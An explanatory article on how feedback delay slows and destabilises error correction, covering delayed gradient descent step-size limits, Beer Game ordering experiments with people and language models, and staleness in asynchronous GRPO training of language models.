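# Feedback delay and the correction of errors in optimisation processes

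## What feedback delay is and how it slows correction

Feedback delay is the time between an action and the moment when an evaluation of that action can change whatever produced it. The delay is minutes for a thermostat but decades for a forester waiting to learn whether a new strain of pine was a good choice. Control engineers study delay because it makes machines oscillate, economists study it in the ordering of stock, and computer scientists study it in training AI systems on evaluations that come late or rarely. It also matters in biology and medicine, since natural selection works through whole lifetimes and a drug's effect on survival may take years to show. Delay lets errors last longer, and it can also make corrections wrong because they respond to a situation that no longer exists.

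### Optimisers, signals and errors

An optimiser is any process that repeatedly changes something in response to evaluations of earlier results, whether or not anyone intends the outcome. Examples include a cook adjusting a recipe and a population of bacteria exposed to an antibiotic. The evaluation signal is the information the optimiser receives about how good a result was. The true outcome is the result the designer cares about, which often becomes visible only late. An error is the distance between what the optimiser currently produces and what would give the best true outcome.

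Gradient descent is the method used to train nearly all modern neural networks. A network has adjustable numbers called parameters, and a loss function measures how badly the network performs on a batch of examples as a single number. The gradient is the slope of that loss with respect to each parameter. At every update, the algorithm multiplies each slope by a step size, η (eta), and subtracts the result from the parameter, which moves the parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The step size, which machine-learning researchers call the learning rate, sets how strongly the optimiser responds to one signal. Ordinarily the slope comes from the same computation that measures the loss, so there is almost no delay, and every parameter gets its own signal at every update.

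Reinforcement learning suits tasks where nobody can supply the right answer but the results can be judged. A program, the agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and one complete attempt at the task is an episode. Temporal-difference learning, a common family of algorithms, estimates the total future reward expected from each action in each situation. After an action, the algorithm adds the new reward to its estimate for the next situation, and moves the old estimate part of the way towards that sum. If the only reward comes at the end of an episode, it may follow dozens of actions, and working out which of them contributed to it is the problem of credit assignment.

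In selection, some variants leave more copies than others, so the next generation contains more of the successful kind. This happens without using slopes or estimates. A plant breeder selects deliberately by keeping seed from the best rows, while selection in the wild happens without anyone intending it. The evaluation signal is the number of copies a variant leaves, so it cannot change the population until those copies exist.

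Feedback can be delayed, sparse or inaccurate, and these are separate defects. Feedback is sparse if there are few evaluation signals relative to the number of decisions they judge, and dense if there are many. Fidelity is how closely the signal agrees with the true outcome. A student whose essay comes back after a month with a comment on every paragraph has late but dense feedback. A bare "pass" the same afternoon is prompt but sparse. A teacher who corrects every line on the spot, but only for handwriting, gives prompt and dense feedback that has low fidelity if the aim is to write well. Designers often trade one quality for another by using a proxy, which is a measure that stands in for the true outcome and is available earlier or is easier to obtain. A proxy usually makes feedback faster at some risk to fidelity.

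### Four parts of the time to correct an error

Before an error goes away, its consequence has to occur, information about the consequence has to reach the optimiser, the optimiser has to distinguish the consequence from ordinary variation, and a correction has to take effect. Each step takes time, and measures that shorten one rarely shorten the others.

In a hypothetical case, a factory that sells 200 washing machines a month switches to a cheaper door seal. The new seal raises the share of machines that leak from 1% to 2%, and the leaks appear about 36 months after sale. Repair firms take two months to pass on their reports. Because the old seal sometimes leaked too, the factory needs reports on about a year's sales to be reasonably sure that the new one is worse. Retooling then takes six months. The factory therefore uses the worse seal for 36 + 2 + 12 + 6 = 56 months and sells 11,200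 machines with it. About 112 more of these machines will leak than would have with the old seal.

The year's worth of sales comes from a standard statistical calculation. Suppose the factory compares two groups of machines, one with each seal. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the seals are equally good (the significance level), and it wants an 80% chance of noticing the difference if it is real (the power). The number of outcomes it needs in each group is roughly

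n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values that correspond to 5% and 80%. With rates of 1% and 2% the formula gives about 2,300. A common correction for small counts raises that to about 2,500, so 2,400 is a fair working figure. In a typical comparison of that size the factory would see about 48 leaks against 24.

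The time needed to collect 2,400 outcomes per group depends on the process. A website that shows each of two page designs a thousand times a second collects them in 2.4 seconds, while a hospital department that performs 100 operations a year by each of two techniques takes 24 years. Smaller differences require many more outcomes, because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates. Telling a rate of 1.1% from one of 1% takes about 163,000 outcomes per group.

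Sparse feedback lengthens this part of the wait. If only one leak in ten reaches the factory's records, the visible rates fall to 0.1% and 0.2%, and the factory needs some 23,500 machines per group, almost ten years of sales. The 36-month delay, by contrast, adds to the wait only once, rather than 2,400 times, because the factory can sell machines while it waits for results from earlier ones. An optimiser that has to see each result before it can make its next attempt must wait out the delay at every attempt.

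Higher sales wouldn't help the factory much either, since they shorten only the twelve months. A test rig that ages a seal in four weeks would save nearly three years, but the factory would then be using wear on the rig as a proxy for leaks in kitchens, and would have to find out how well the two agree.

### How large a correction a delay allows

So far the factory has waited for good evidence before it changed anything. Many optimisers do not wait. They go on correcting while earlier signals are still in transit, and a one-line equation describes what happens then:

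e(t+1) = e(t) − η · e(t−d)

Here e(t) is the error after t updates, η is the step size and d is the feedback delay, counted in updates. Each update subtracts a fraction η of the error from d updates ago. Without delay, each update multiplies the error by 1 − η, so a step size of 1 removes it in one update.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PipeMare*, derived this equation, with an added noise term, from gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. In their version, η is the learning rate times the curvature of the bowl. They studied hardware that spreads a neural network over a chain of processors, where some slopes are computed from slightly out-of-date parameters. The number d can cover more than one kind of lag. Sintes, Bušić and Zhu (2026), in *Structural Equivalence and Learning Dynamics in Delayed Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that for cooperating agents with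 fixed policies, a lag in seeing and a lag in acting add up to one longer lag in seeing. In the factory example, this means adding the delay from slow reports to the delay from slow retooling.

To find out when the corrections settle, suppose that the error multiplies by the same factor z at every update. Putting this into the equation gives z^(d+1) − z^d + η = 0. The solutions may be complex numbers, which stand for swings back and forth. If all of them have a size below 1, the error dies away; if any has a size above 1, it grows. As the step size rises from zero, a solution first reaches size 1 when

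η = 2 · sin(π / (4d + 2))

and corrections settle only for step sizes below that value. Yang and colleagues proved the limit for their training model. It is older than that: Matsunaga, in *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*, credits it to Levin and colleagues and to Kuruklis. At the limit itself the error swings for ever, and one full swing takes 4d + 2 updates, about four times the delay.

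The limit on step size is stricter if the error must shrink to zero without crossing it. In *A Survey on the Oscillation of Solutions*, Kikina and Stavroulakis attribute this limit to 1989 work by Erbe and Zhang. If the step size is above d^d/(d+1)^(d+1), where d is the delay in steps, the error keeps crossing zero in every run of the equation. With a smaller step size, it can approach zero from one side.

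| Delay d (updates) | Corrections settle if η is below | Largest η without oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 0.0037 |

For long delays, both limits fall in proportion to 1/d, so ten times the delay allows about a tenth of the step. The next table shows four runs of the equation. Each starts with an error of 1 that has lasted long enough for every signal in transit to carry that same value.

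| Update | η = 0.5, d = 0 | η = 0.5, d = 1 | η = 0.5, d = 4 | η = 0.08, d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.13 | −0.25 | −0.50 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.06 | −0.25 | −1.00 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.03 | −0.13 | −1.50 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.00 | −1.75 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.25 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
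| 23 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −4.66 | 0.03 |

With a step size of 0.5 and a delay of four updates, the error is gone after two corrections. But the next three signals date from before those corrections, and the optimiser subtracts another 0.5 for each. When the first signal showing the overshoot arrives, the error is already larger than it was at the start and has the opposite sign. The response to that signal then overshoots by even more. People who order stock under delay make much the same mistake. Cutting the step size to 0.08 removes the swings, but the error then takes 23 updates to fall to 0.03, compared with five for a step size of 0.5 without delay.

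The same pattern appears in experiments. Yang and colleagues ran a simulation with noise in the signal, and it diverged quickly with a step size of 0.2 and a delay of 10. The maximum step size in the table for that delay is 0.15. They also ran delayed gradient descent on a real regression problem with 12 parameters, and the largest step size that converged again scaled as 1/delay.

Noise in the feedback also favours small steps. In the equation without delay, random errors in the signal make the optimiser fluctuate around its target with a variance of η/(2 − η) times that of the noise. A step size of 0.5 passes on a third of the noise variance and a step size of 0.05 about a fortieth, because small steps in effect average over many signals. Small steps therefore help with both late and noisy feedback, but they also slow the correction of errors.

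The alternative to small steps is to take a large step and wait for its result before taking another. Waiting shortens the delay d because d is counted in updates rather than months. A firm that hears from its customers after ten months has a delay of about ten if it revises its product monthly, and almost none if it revises once a year. In the example with d = 4, an optimiser that halves the error and waits for the result before halving it again reduces the error to 0.03 by update 21, about as fast as the run with small steps.

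A known lower bound explains this near-tie. In *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates* (2018), Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro proved that for a large family of gradient-based methods, the number of updates must, in the worst case, grow in proportion to the delay. Their guarantee for plain delayed gradient descent requires a step size that shrinks as 1/(d + 1), as in the table. In *DREAM*, Gürbüzbalaban, Rafı and colleagues (2026) note that a method that waits for each answer already matches the order of this lower bound, though it ignores the signals that arrive while it waits.

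Delay also reduces or removes the advantage of momentum methods, which add part of the previous move to each new one. Momentum helps on a loss shaped like a long valley, steep across and almost flat along. The condition number κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest. Without delay, plain gradient descent needs a number of updates proportional to κ, while good momentum methods need a number proportional to its square root. For κ = 10,000, that means 10,000 updates versus 100, constants aside. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues proved that the two classic momentum methods, with constant settings and an update at every step, lose this square-root scaling under any fixed delay, however they are tuned. With a delay of one update, Nesterov's method (the better of the two) keeps part of the gain, needing about 460 updates in the same example. With a delay of two or more, it scales like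 plain gradient descent. Their own method recovers the square-root scaling by measuring the slope further ahead, at a distance that grows with the delay. The proofs assume exact slopes and a constant delay, which real systems seldom have.

Some theorists measure the effect of delay by regret, the optimiser's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret when outcomes come from a stable random source and multiplies it when they may follow any pattern. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits regret into the amount the learner would have had without delay and a term for how far its predictions drift before feedback arrives. Delay therefore adds little regret when the predictions drift little, which again favours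 small steps.

None of this helps when the signal has low fidelity. Suppose the signal always reads 0.2 too high. The equation then settles at a true error of −0.2, where the signal reads zero, for every delay and step size that allow it to settle. Shortening the delay only makes the optimiser reach this wrong value sooner. *IGT-OMD* (2026), a paper on learning from delayed feedback, analyses the same recurrence with a constant bias and finds the same permanent offset.

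### Late signals that can still find their action

If a laboratory returns blood tests a week late with the patients' names on them, its doctors lose a week. If the names are missing and each doctor assumes that a result belongs to the patient in the room, the delay causes a loss of fidelity, because the doctors match accurate results to the wrong patients.

The same thing happens inside a learning algorithm. Temporal-difference learning credits each reward to the action just taken, so if rewards arrive k steps late, it credits them to actions taken k steps after the ones that earned them. Sintes and colleagues tested this on a small grid where two simulated agents had to pass through a gap in a wall and stand on their targets at the same time. The reward was minus one for each step and ten for reaching both targets. In the simplest version, the agents credited late rewards to current actions,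 and the episode ended before the last k rewards arrived. The agents did badly because they never received the reward for reaching the goal. A second version collected the outstanding rewards at the end but still credited them to the wrong actions, so the learning was still faulty. In the third, the algorithm held each action in a buffer until its own reward arrived, and the agents learned as well as agents with no reward delay. The memory this required grew in proportion to k.

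An optimiser can still go wrong when it knows which moment each signal belongs to. In the diverging run above, every signal was accurate and belonged to a known moment, but the optimiser treated an error from four updates earlier as the present one and ignored the corrections it had made since. If it had kept a list of those corrections, it could have subtracted them from the old reading to get the exact present error, and the run would have followed the first column of the table. Sintes and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that do not interfere with one another's movements. To act as well as the delay permits, such an agent needs only the last observed position and the actions chosen since. The subtraction requires knowing what each correction does, so an optimiser that is still learning this has to take smaller steps or wait.

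## The Beer Game: people ordering stock under delay

People who order stock usually know what they have ordered and what has arrived, so they could allow for corrections still on the way. The Beer Game, a management exercise developed at MIT in the 1960s, shows how much they use that knowledge.

Four players run a beer supply chain. The retailer sells to customers and orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week, every player ships what their stock allows and decides only how much to order. An order takes about two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes two more to arrive, so the feedback delay is at least four weeks (three at the factory), and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not confer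 and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Customers buy four cases a week until week 5, when they start buying eight a week for the rest of the game.

### How a shortage turns into a glut

Two imaginary shopkeepers, Ada and Ben, have a supplier that never runs out and delivers every order four weeks later. Both want 12 cases on the shelf. Each week Ada orders what her customers just bought plus half the gap between 12 and her current stock. Ben does the same, but he includes beer in transit in both his target and his stock. When he sells eight cases a week, his target is 36 cases, with 12 on the shelf and 24 in transit. Both round to whole cases, and negative stock means beer owed to customers.

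| Week | Ada's stock | Ada's order | Ben's stock | Ben's order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 16 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 8 | −4 | 16 | −4 | 9 |
| 9 | −2 | 15 | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 13 | 8 | 8 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 12 | 16 | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| 13 | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 30 | 0 | 12 | 8 |
| 18 | 15 | 7 | 12 | 8 |
| 22 | −7 | 18 | 12 | 8 |

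Neither Ben nor Ada can prevent the shortage in week 8. When demand doubled, four deliveries of four cases each were already on their way, and together these fell 16 cases short of sales. Ben orders 16 extra cases and has a full shelf again by week 13. Ada orders 34 extra between weeks 5 and 11, because every week she orders again for a gap that her earlier orders will fill. When the surplus arrives, she stops ordering for three weeks, which causes a second shortage worse than the first. Her rule is the delayed-correction equation with a delay of three updates and a step size of 0.5, a little above the limit of about 0.45.

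In the full game, Ada's orders would also be her wholesaler's demand. The wholesaler would see orders of 16 when customers want eight, and would add his own correction before ordering from the distributor. Once he ran out of beer, Ada's deliveries would slow.

### What the players did

The classic analysis is Sterman's *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1989), which first appeared as a working paper in 1987. Over four years he collected the records of 48 games with 192 players. Players kept their books by hand, and discarding the games with serious bookkeeping errors left 11 games with 44 players, a mixture of MIT students and business executives. The games with the largest swings and highest costs were slightly more likely to contain such errors, so the remaining sample slightly overstates how well people played.

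The average team spent $2,028. For comparison, Sterman simulated a simple ordering rule that used only the information each player had, and searched for the settings with the lowest cost, which was $204. A more sophisticated rule might do better, so the average team spent at least about ten times what was achievable.

| Position | Average peak order (cases) | Average week of peak | Average cost | Benchmark cost |
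|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | $380 | $54 |

After customers raised their purchases by four cases, the factory's orders rose by 28. Researchers call this growth of swings along a supply chain the bullwhip effect. Backlogs peaked at an average of 35 cases, mostly between weeks 20 and 25. Stocks then overshot to an average peak of 40 cases between weeks 25 and 30. One full swing took about 21 weeks, although customer demand did not oscillate.

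To find out how people had chosen their orders, Sterman fitted this rule to each player's record:

order = expected demand + α × (S′ − stock − β × pending orders)

Orders cannot fall below zero. Expected demand is the player's forecast of the next incoming order, and S′ is the target. Pending orders, which the literature calls the supply line, are goods ordered but not yet received. The step size α is the share of the gap that the player tries to close each week. The number β is the share of pending orders that the player takes into account, so it is 0 for Ada and 1 for Ben.

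On average, the rule accounted for 71% of the variation in a player's orders. The average values of α and β were 0.26 and 0.34, compared with 1 for both in the benchmark. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of their pending orders. A player who counts all pending orders can safely close the whole gap at once, and small steps are only a second-best remedy for someone who doesn't.

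The player at the "Grizzly" factory had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0, so they ignored pending orders and ordered about two thirds of the missing beer each week for three weeks before any of it arrived. When the distributor's orders rose from four to 20 cases, the factory's orders rose to 50, and its stock later reached 69 unwanted cases. At the "Suds" factory, the distributor's orders rose further, to 50. But that player counted pending orders in full and closed about a third of the gap each week, and the factory's orders swung slightly less than the distributor's.

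After the games, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave with a peak somewhere between 12 and 40 cases, and some refused to believe the true figures. They had made a credit assignment error, attributing to customers a swing that their own earlier orders had caused. This led many of them to want better demand forecasts, which are the wrong remedy because even a perfect forecast would not stop someone like Ada from ordering the same beer several times.

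### Does certainty about demand help?

Sterman's players didn't know that demand would jump and then stay constant, so some over-ordering might have been a sensible response to signs of a boom. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed most of this reason for over-ordering. They told 44 business students that weekly demand would be a random whole number from 0 to 8, each equally likely, and left this written on the board throughout. In theory, once stocks are at the right level, the best policy is to pass on exactly the order one receives, which produces no bullwhip.

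The swings still grew at 82% of the links between one player and the next. An extra case in stock lowered a player's order by 0.24 cases on average, while an extra case on order lowered it by only 0.03. All 44 players gave pending orders less weight than stock. In a less formal session with 20 logistics professionals, many of whom already knew the game, the swings grew at 75% of the links.

Croson and Donohue then showed another 44 students a chart of every player's stock levels. Orders varied less, mainly at the distributor and the factory, where players could see shortages developing further down the chain. Yet 42 of the 44 still gave too little weight to pending orders.

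### Distrust of partners

The players may also have had reason to distrust one another. A retailer who expects the wholesaler to run out may want spare stock and doubt that beer on order will arrive on time. Croson, Donohue and colleagues (2012), in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, tested this with 160 participants in four experiments. Customers bought exactly four cases every week, and a quiz confirmed that every player knew this. In the basic version the chain also started in balance, so each player could have ordered four cases every week.

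None of the ten teams stayed close to that. The factories' peak orders averaged 215 cases, excluding two teams with extreme results. The median player counted 8% of pending orders. Some participants wrote afterwards that they knew four was the right order but didn't trust their teammates to place it. They ordered extra as a precaution, which pushed their suppliers into a shortage.

In the second experiment, the researchers told everyone the best rule: add pending orders to stock, and order enough to bring the total up to a stated target. In the third, computers that followed this rule played the other three positions, and the human player knew it. Both changes reduced the swings significantly. Players still neglected pending orders in the third experiment, where the median β was only 0.14, compared with 0.10 in the second, which suggests that distrust was not the whole explanation. These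 medians exclude players who made no mistakes, because β cannot be estimated when someone always orders the same amount. Judging by the counts, eight of the 35 people analysed in the third experiment ordered four cases every week, and nobody did so in the first two. The individual estimates are also rather imprecise.

Distrust therefore seems to explain part of why players first stop ordering four cases, while neglect of pending orders explains why a small departure from four grows. The fourth experiment is consistent with this explanation. Croson and colleagues gave each player 12 spare cases at the start, which made shortages less likely without making partners more predictable, and the swings were again smaller than in the basic version.

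In an earlier experiment, which Sterman published as *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (1989), each player made the investment decisions for a simulated economy alone, with no partners to distrust. Players had complete information and no time limit, but they again produced large cycles and again failed to allow for investments already under way.

### How much is due to the game itself

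Another possibility is that nobody could play the game well. Its delays and lack of communication do affect the results, and teams of very different people produced similar waves. Sterman contrasts hammering in a nail with ordering dinner. Each blow of the hammer has an immediate result, so there are no pending corrections to take into account. A diner who ordered again every time the waiter passed because he was still hungry would end up with a table full of meals.

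The benchmark rule had the same delays and limited information as the players, but its costs were a tenth of theirs. The players responded to shortages and surpluses in the right direction and by moderate amounts. A reasonable optimiser can therefore overcorrect badly just by ignoring corrections it has already made that have yet to take effect.

The Beer Game is weaker evidence on how performance changes with the length of the delay, since these experiments kept the basic delays fixed. In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) used a task in which each decision changed the stock and also had a side effect on the disturbance that the player was trying to offset, much as a shop that cuts prices to clear its shelves may attract more customers later. He varied the strength of the side effect and how late it came. Stronger side effects made people perform worse, whether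 they helped or hindered the correction, but he detected no effect of the delay. This isn't strong evidence that delay is harmless, because an effect could have gone undetected and the delay he varied was in the side effect, not in the time between an order and its delivery.

Diehl and Sterman (1995), in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, also varied delay and feedback strength separately. Their study is one of a group of experiments with simulated management tasks, and many of these experiments found that people did worse under longer delays. Croson and Donohue cite Diehl and Sterman's study as further evidence that people still neglect pending orders when given extra information.

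Sterman found the same pattern in American industry as in the game. From 1947 to 1987, output of raw and intermediate materials fluctuated more than output of consumer goods, and peaked later. But other things that the game leaves out, such as bulk ordering and price promotions, could also cause that pattern. Sterman also thought it implausible that real managers forget their own orders. He suggested that in trades such as commercial construction, each firm knows its own unfinished projects but not its competitors', so the industry as a whole behaves like Ada.

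### Language models as players

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put language models in all four positions and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students who had played under the same conditions. Older models' costs were roughly double the students'. Newer models that reason at length before answering did better. Without special help, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% and Qwen-3 4B, a small open model, cut them by 77%.

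Costs varied widely between runs. Over 30 runs with identical customer demand, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst run cost 8,644. Long and colleagues looked more closely at Qwen-3 4B and found that its orders varied more between runs further up the chain and in later weeks. They then took 10 or 100 answers from the model for each decision and used the most common one. This didn't steady the orders, as it should have if the variation came from random slips. Long and colleagues attribute the variation to systematic errors such as overreacting to backlogs and neglecting pending orders. Telling the models what was in the pipeline helped little and often made the swings worse, whereas the students in 2006 benefited more from seeing everyone's stock.

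Models and people may both make this mistake and still order differently. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, ran models without extended reasoning through nine published experiments on business decisions, including Croson and Donohue's. The models often reproduced the direction of the human effects, but the spread of their answers often didn't match that of the human answers. Spread matters in a supply chain because one extreme order can disrupt ordering at every stage further up.

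A spending limit on each order reduced costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and by 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The limit restricts how much a player can order in a panic but doesn't teach the player to count stock already on the way. Long and colleagues got the largest gains in reliability from further training with reinforcement learning, using a reward that reflected the cost to the whole chain.

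## Training language models on out-of-date attempts

The kind of reinforcement learning that steadied the language models' orders also has a feedback delay. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To improve it at mathematics, a training program gives it problems, lets it write complete attempts, checks the answers and updates the parameters to make attempts like the correct ones more likely. Checking an answer takes almost no time, but writing an attempt can take a long time, and some attempts are many times longer than others. If 511 attempts in a batch of 512 finish within two minutes and the last takes ten, most of the machines sit idle for eight minutes before the next update.

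Asynchronous training removes the wait. Some machines continuously write attempts using a copy of the model, while others, called the learner, keep updating the model itself. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable Asynchrony* that earlier asynchronous systems ran up to three times as fast as synchronous ones. The drawback is that the model has usually changed by the time the learner uses an attempt. This feedback delay is called the attempt's staleness, and it is measured as the number of updates the model has received since the version that wrote the attempt.

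*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides staleness into the part that builds up while an attempt is being written and the part that builds up in the queue. If version 100 writes an attempt while the learner moves on to version 103, and the attempt then waits until version 108, it collects three updates of staleness during writing and five in the queue. Long attempts always collect some staleness during writing. The waiting part is avoidable, because a long queue doesn't make a fully occupied learner any faster. When Li and colleagues varied the staleness limit for the eight-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, more staleness slowed early learning, most clearly at a limit of eight updates.

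### How GRPO scores an attempt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this kind of training. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, and a checking program gives each a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then computes an advantage for every attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

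In practice, a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, it gets +2.65, so a success counts for more on a harder problem. The learner makes the tokens in attempts with positive advantages more likely and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely. When every attempt fails, all advantages are zero and the problem provides no signal.

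GRPO also partly corrects for changes in the model since it wrote the attempt. For each token, it divides the probability that the current model gives the token by the probability that the older version gave it, and multiplies the advantage by this ratio. A token that has become twice as likely therefore counts double. To prevent large jumps, GRPO clips the ratio to a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. It stops raising the probability of a token from a good attempt once the ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a token from a bad attempt once the ratio falls below 0.8.

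### How staleness biases an update

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied a simple arrangement in which the writing machines receive a fresh copy of the model every S updates, where S is the synchronisation interval. With S = 8, the attempts used in the learner's first update after a synchronisation have a staleness of 0. Staleness then rises by 1 with each update until it reaches 7, and returns to 0 after the next synchronisation. The average staleness is (S − 1)/2, or 3.5 when S = 8.

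Suppose that at a synchronisation the model solves a certain kind of problem in 10% of its attempts, and a few updates later it would solve it in 30%. Training still uses attempts from the older version. GRPO corrects for this with a ratio computed token by token, which adjusts for how likely the current model is to write each token but not for how likely it is to write the text before that token. Clipping then removes part of this correction. The correction would be exact on average if GRPO instead multiplied each attempt's advantage by the ratio for the whole attempt, and if the advantages did not depend on the older version.

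The advantages are also out of date, because GRPO compares each attempt with others from the older version. If the success rate has risen from 10% to 30%, the standard deviation of the rewards has risen from 0.30 to 0.46. Dividing by the older, smaller number makes the push towards success about 50% stronger than it would be with fresh attempts. On easier problems the push is too weak, by about a third if the success rate has risen from 70% to 90%. The effect therefore reinforces the model's latest change on hard problems and opposes it on easy ones. These figures are for large groups, and Song and colleagues show that the effect disappears in groups of two or three. Clipping tends to oppose recent changes, so the net direction of the bias isn't obvious in advance.

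Each update moves the model's parameters by an amount proportional to the step size η. So k updates after it is synchronised with the copy that writes the attempts, the model can be at most about k·η away from that copy. Song and colleagues prove that, if GRPO's updates vary smoothly with the parameters, the bias from training on out-of-date attempts is at most proportional to this distance. The bound rises from zero after each synchronisation and returns to zero at the next.

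### What theory predicts

The theory of delayed gradient descent gives some reason for optimism. In *A Tight Convergence Analysis for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Delayed Updates*, Arjevani, Shamir and Srebro proved that the number of updates needed grows in proportion to the delay τ (tau) in the worst case, but this result is for gradients without noise. In that worst case, 1,600 updates with a delay of 16 achieve about as much as 100 updates without delay.

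Noise changes the comparison. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, they bound the expected excess loss after k updates by

σ²/(λk) + μD² · exp(−λk / (10μτ))

where σ² is the variance of the noise, μ and λ are the largest and smallest curvatures of the loss, and D is the starting distance from the minimum. The delay τ appears only in the second term, which shrinks exponentially, while the noise term shrinks only as 1/k. After enough updates almost all the remaining error is due to noise, and the learner would have to average over that noise even if its slopes were up to date. "Enough" means well above τ times the condition number μ/λ.

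The slopes in reinforcement learning are very noisy because each is computed from a limited number of attempts. This noise may make staleness less harmful, but it does not raise the limit on step size, above which the delayed-correction equation diverges with or without noise. The proof also assumes a bowl-shaped loss that stays the same during training, whereas in reinforcement learning each change to the model also changes the attempts it will write, and therefore the data used to compute the slopes.

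Joulani and colleagues derived their contrast between multiplied and added regret from two ways of handling late results. If results may follow any pattern, their algorithm runs several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm and gives each decision to a copy that isn't waiting for feedback. A constant delay of 15 rounds requires 16 copies. Suppose one copy without delay has a regret of √n after n rounds, which is 100 after 10,000 rounds. With the delay, each of the 16 copies handles 625 rounds and has a regret of 25, so the total regret is 400, four times what it would be without delay.

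If the results for each option come from a stable random source, an old result is as informative as a new one. A single copy of the algorithm can store late results and use them in any order. The only drawback is that it may choose a poor option up to 15 extra times while results are outstanding, however long the run lasts. Joulani and colleagues believed this contrast between multiplying and adding is real, but they could cite matching lower bounds only for problems where the learner also finds out how the options it didn't choose would have done.

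Training a language model partly resembles both cases. The problems and the checking program stay the same, as with the stable source. But the attempts come from the model, and they change as it learns new methods. An old attempt is therefore not a full substitute for a new one, and neither theorem gives a limit on how stale the attempts in GRPO can be.

### When uncorrected GRPO collapses

Song and colleagues measured this directly. They trained two small Llama models, with one and three billion parameters, on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, using GRPO without any further correction for staleness. They combined three synchronisation intervals with four constant step sizes, which made 12 runs per model. A run collapsed if the average reward on its training attempts dropped suddenly and severely. The two models gave identical results:

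| Synchronisation interval S | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5×10⁻⁷ | η = 2×10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | collapse at 32 updates | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product S·η. Every run was stable when the product was 1.6×10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2×10⁻⁶ or more. In additional runs of the larger model at S = 32, a step size of 8×10⁻⁸ (a product of 2.56×10⁻⁶) was still stable, which narrowed the gap between these limits. An engineer who doubles the synchronisation interval therefore has to halve the step size, as the delayed-correction equation also requires for long delays. This can cancel the benefit of asynchronous training, because training usually needs more updates when they are smaller.

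The timing of a collapse depended only on the step size, η. In every run that collapsed, η multiplied by the number of updates before the collapse was 3.2×10⁻⁵. At a step size of 10⁻⁶, for example, the models collapsed at 32 updates whether they synchronised every 8, 16 or 32 updates. The delayed-correction equation doesn't predict this, because its error grows at a rate that depends on the delay as well as the step size.

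The agreement is less exact than it looks. Song and colleagues dated each collapse by the first copy of the model whose attempts showed it, and new copies appear only every S updates. With S = 32, a collapse dated to 32 updates means the first new copy was already bad, and the model could have failed at any earlier point. Most settings also had only one run, though three runs of the larger model at S = 32 gave the same dates.

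Qwen3-8B, trained on a different set of problems with S = 16, collapsed after 64, 128 and 320 updates at the three larger step sizes. Collapse time was again proportional to 1/η, but the constant was 6.4×10⁻⁵, twice as large as for Llama. An engineer using another model therefore has to measure these figures again.

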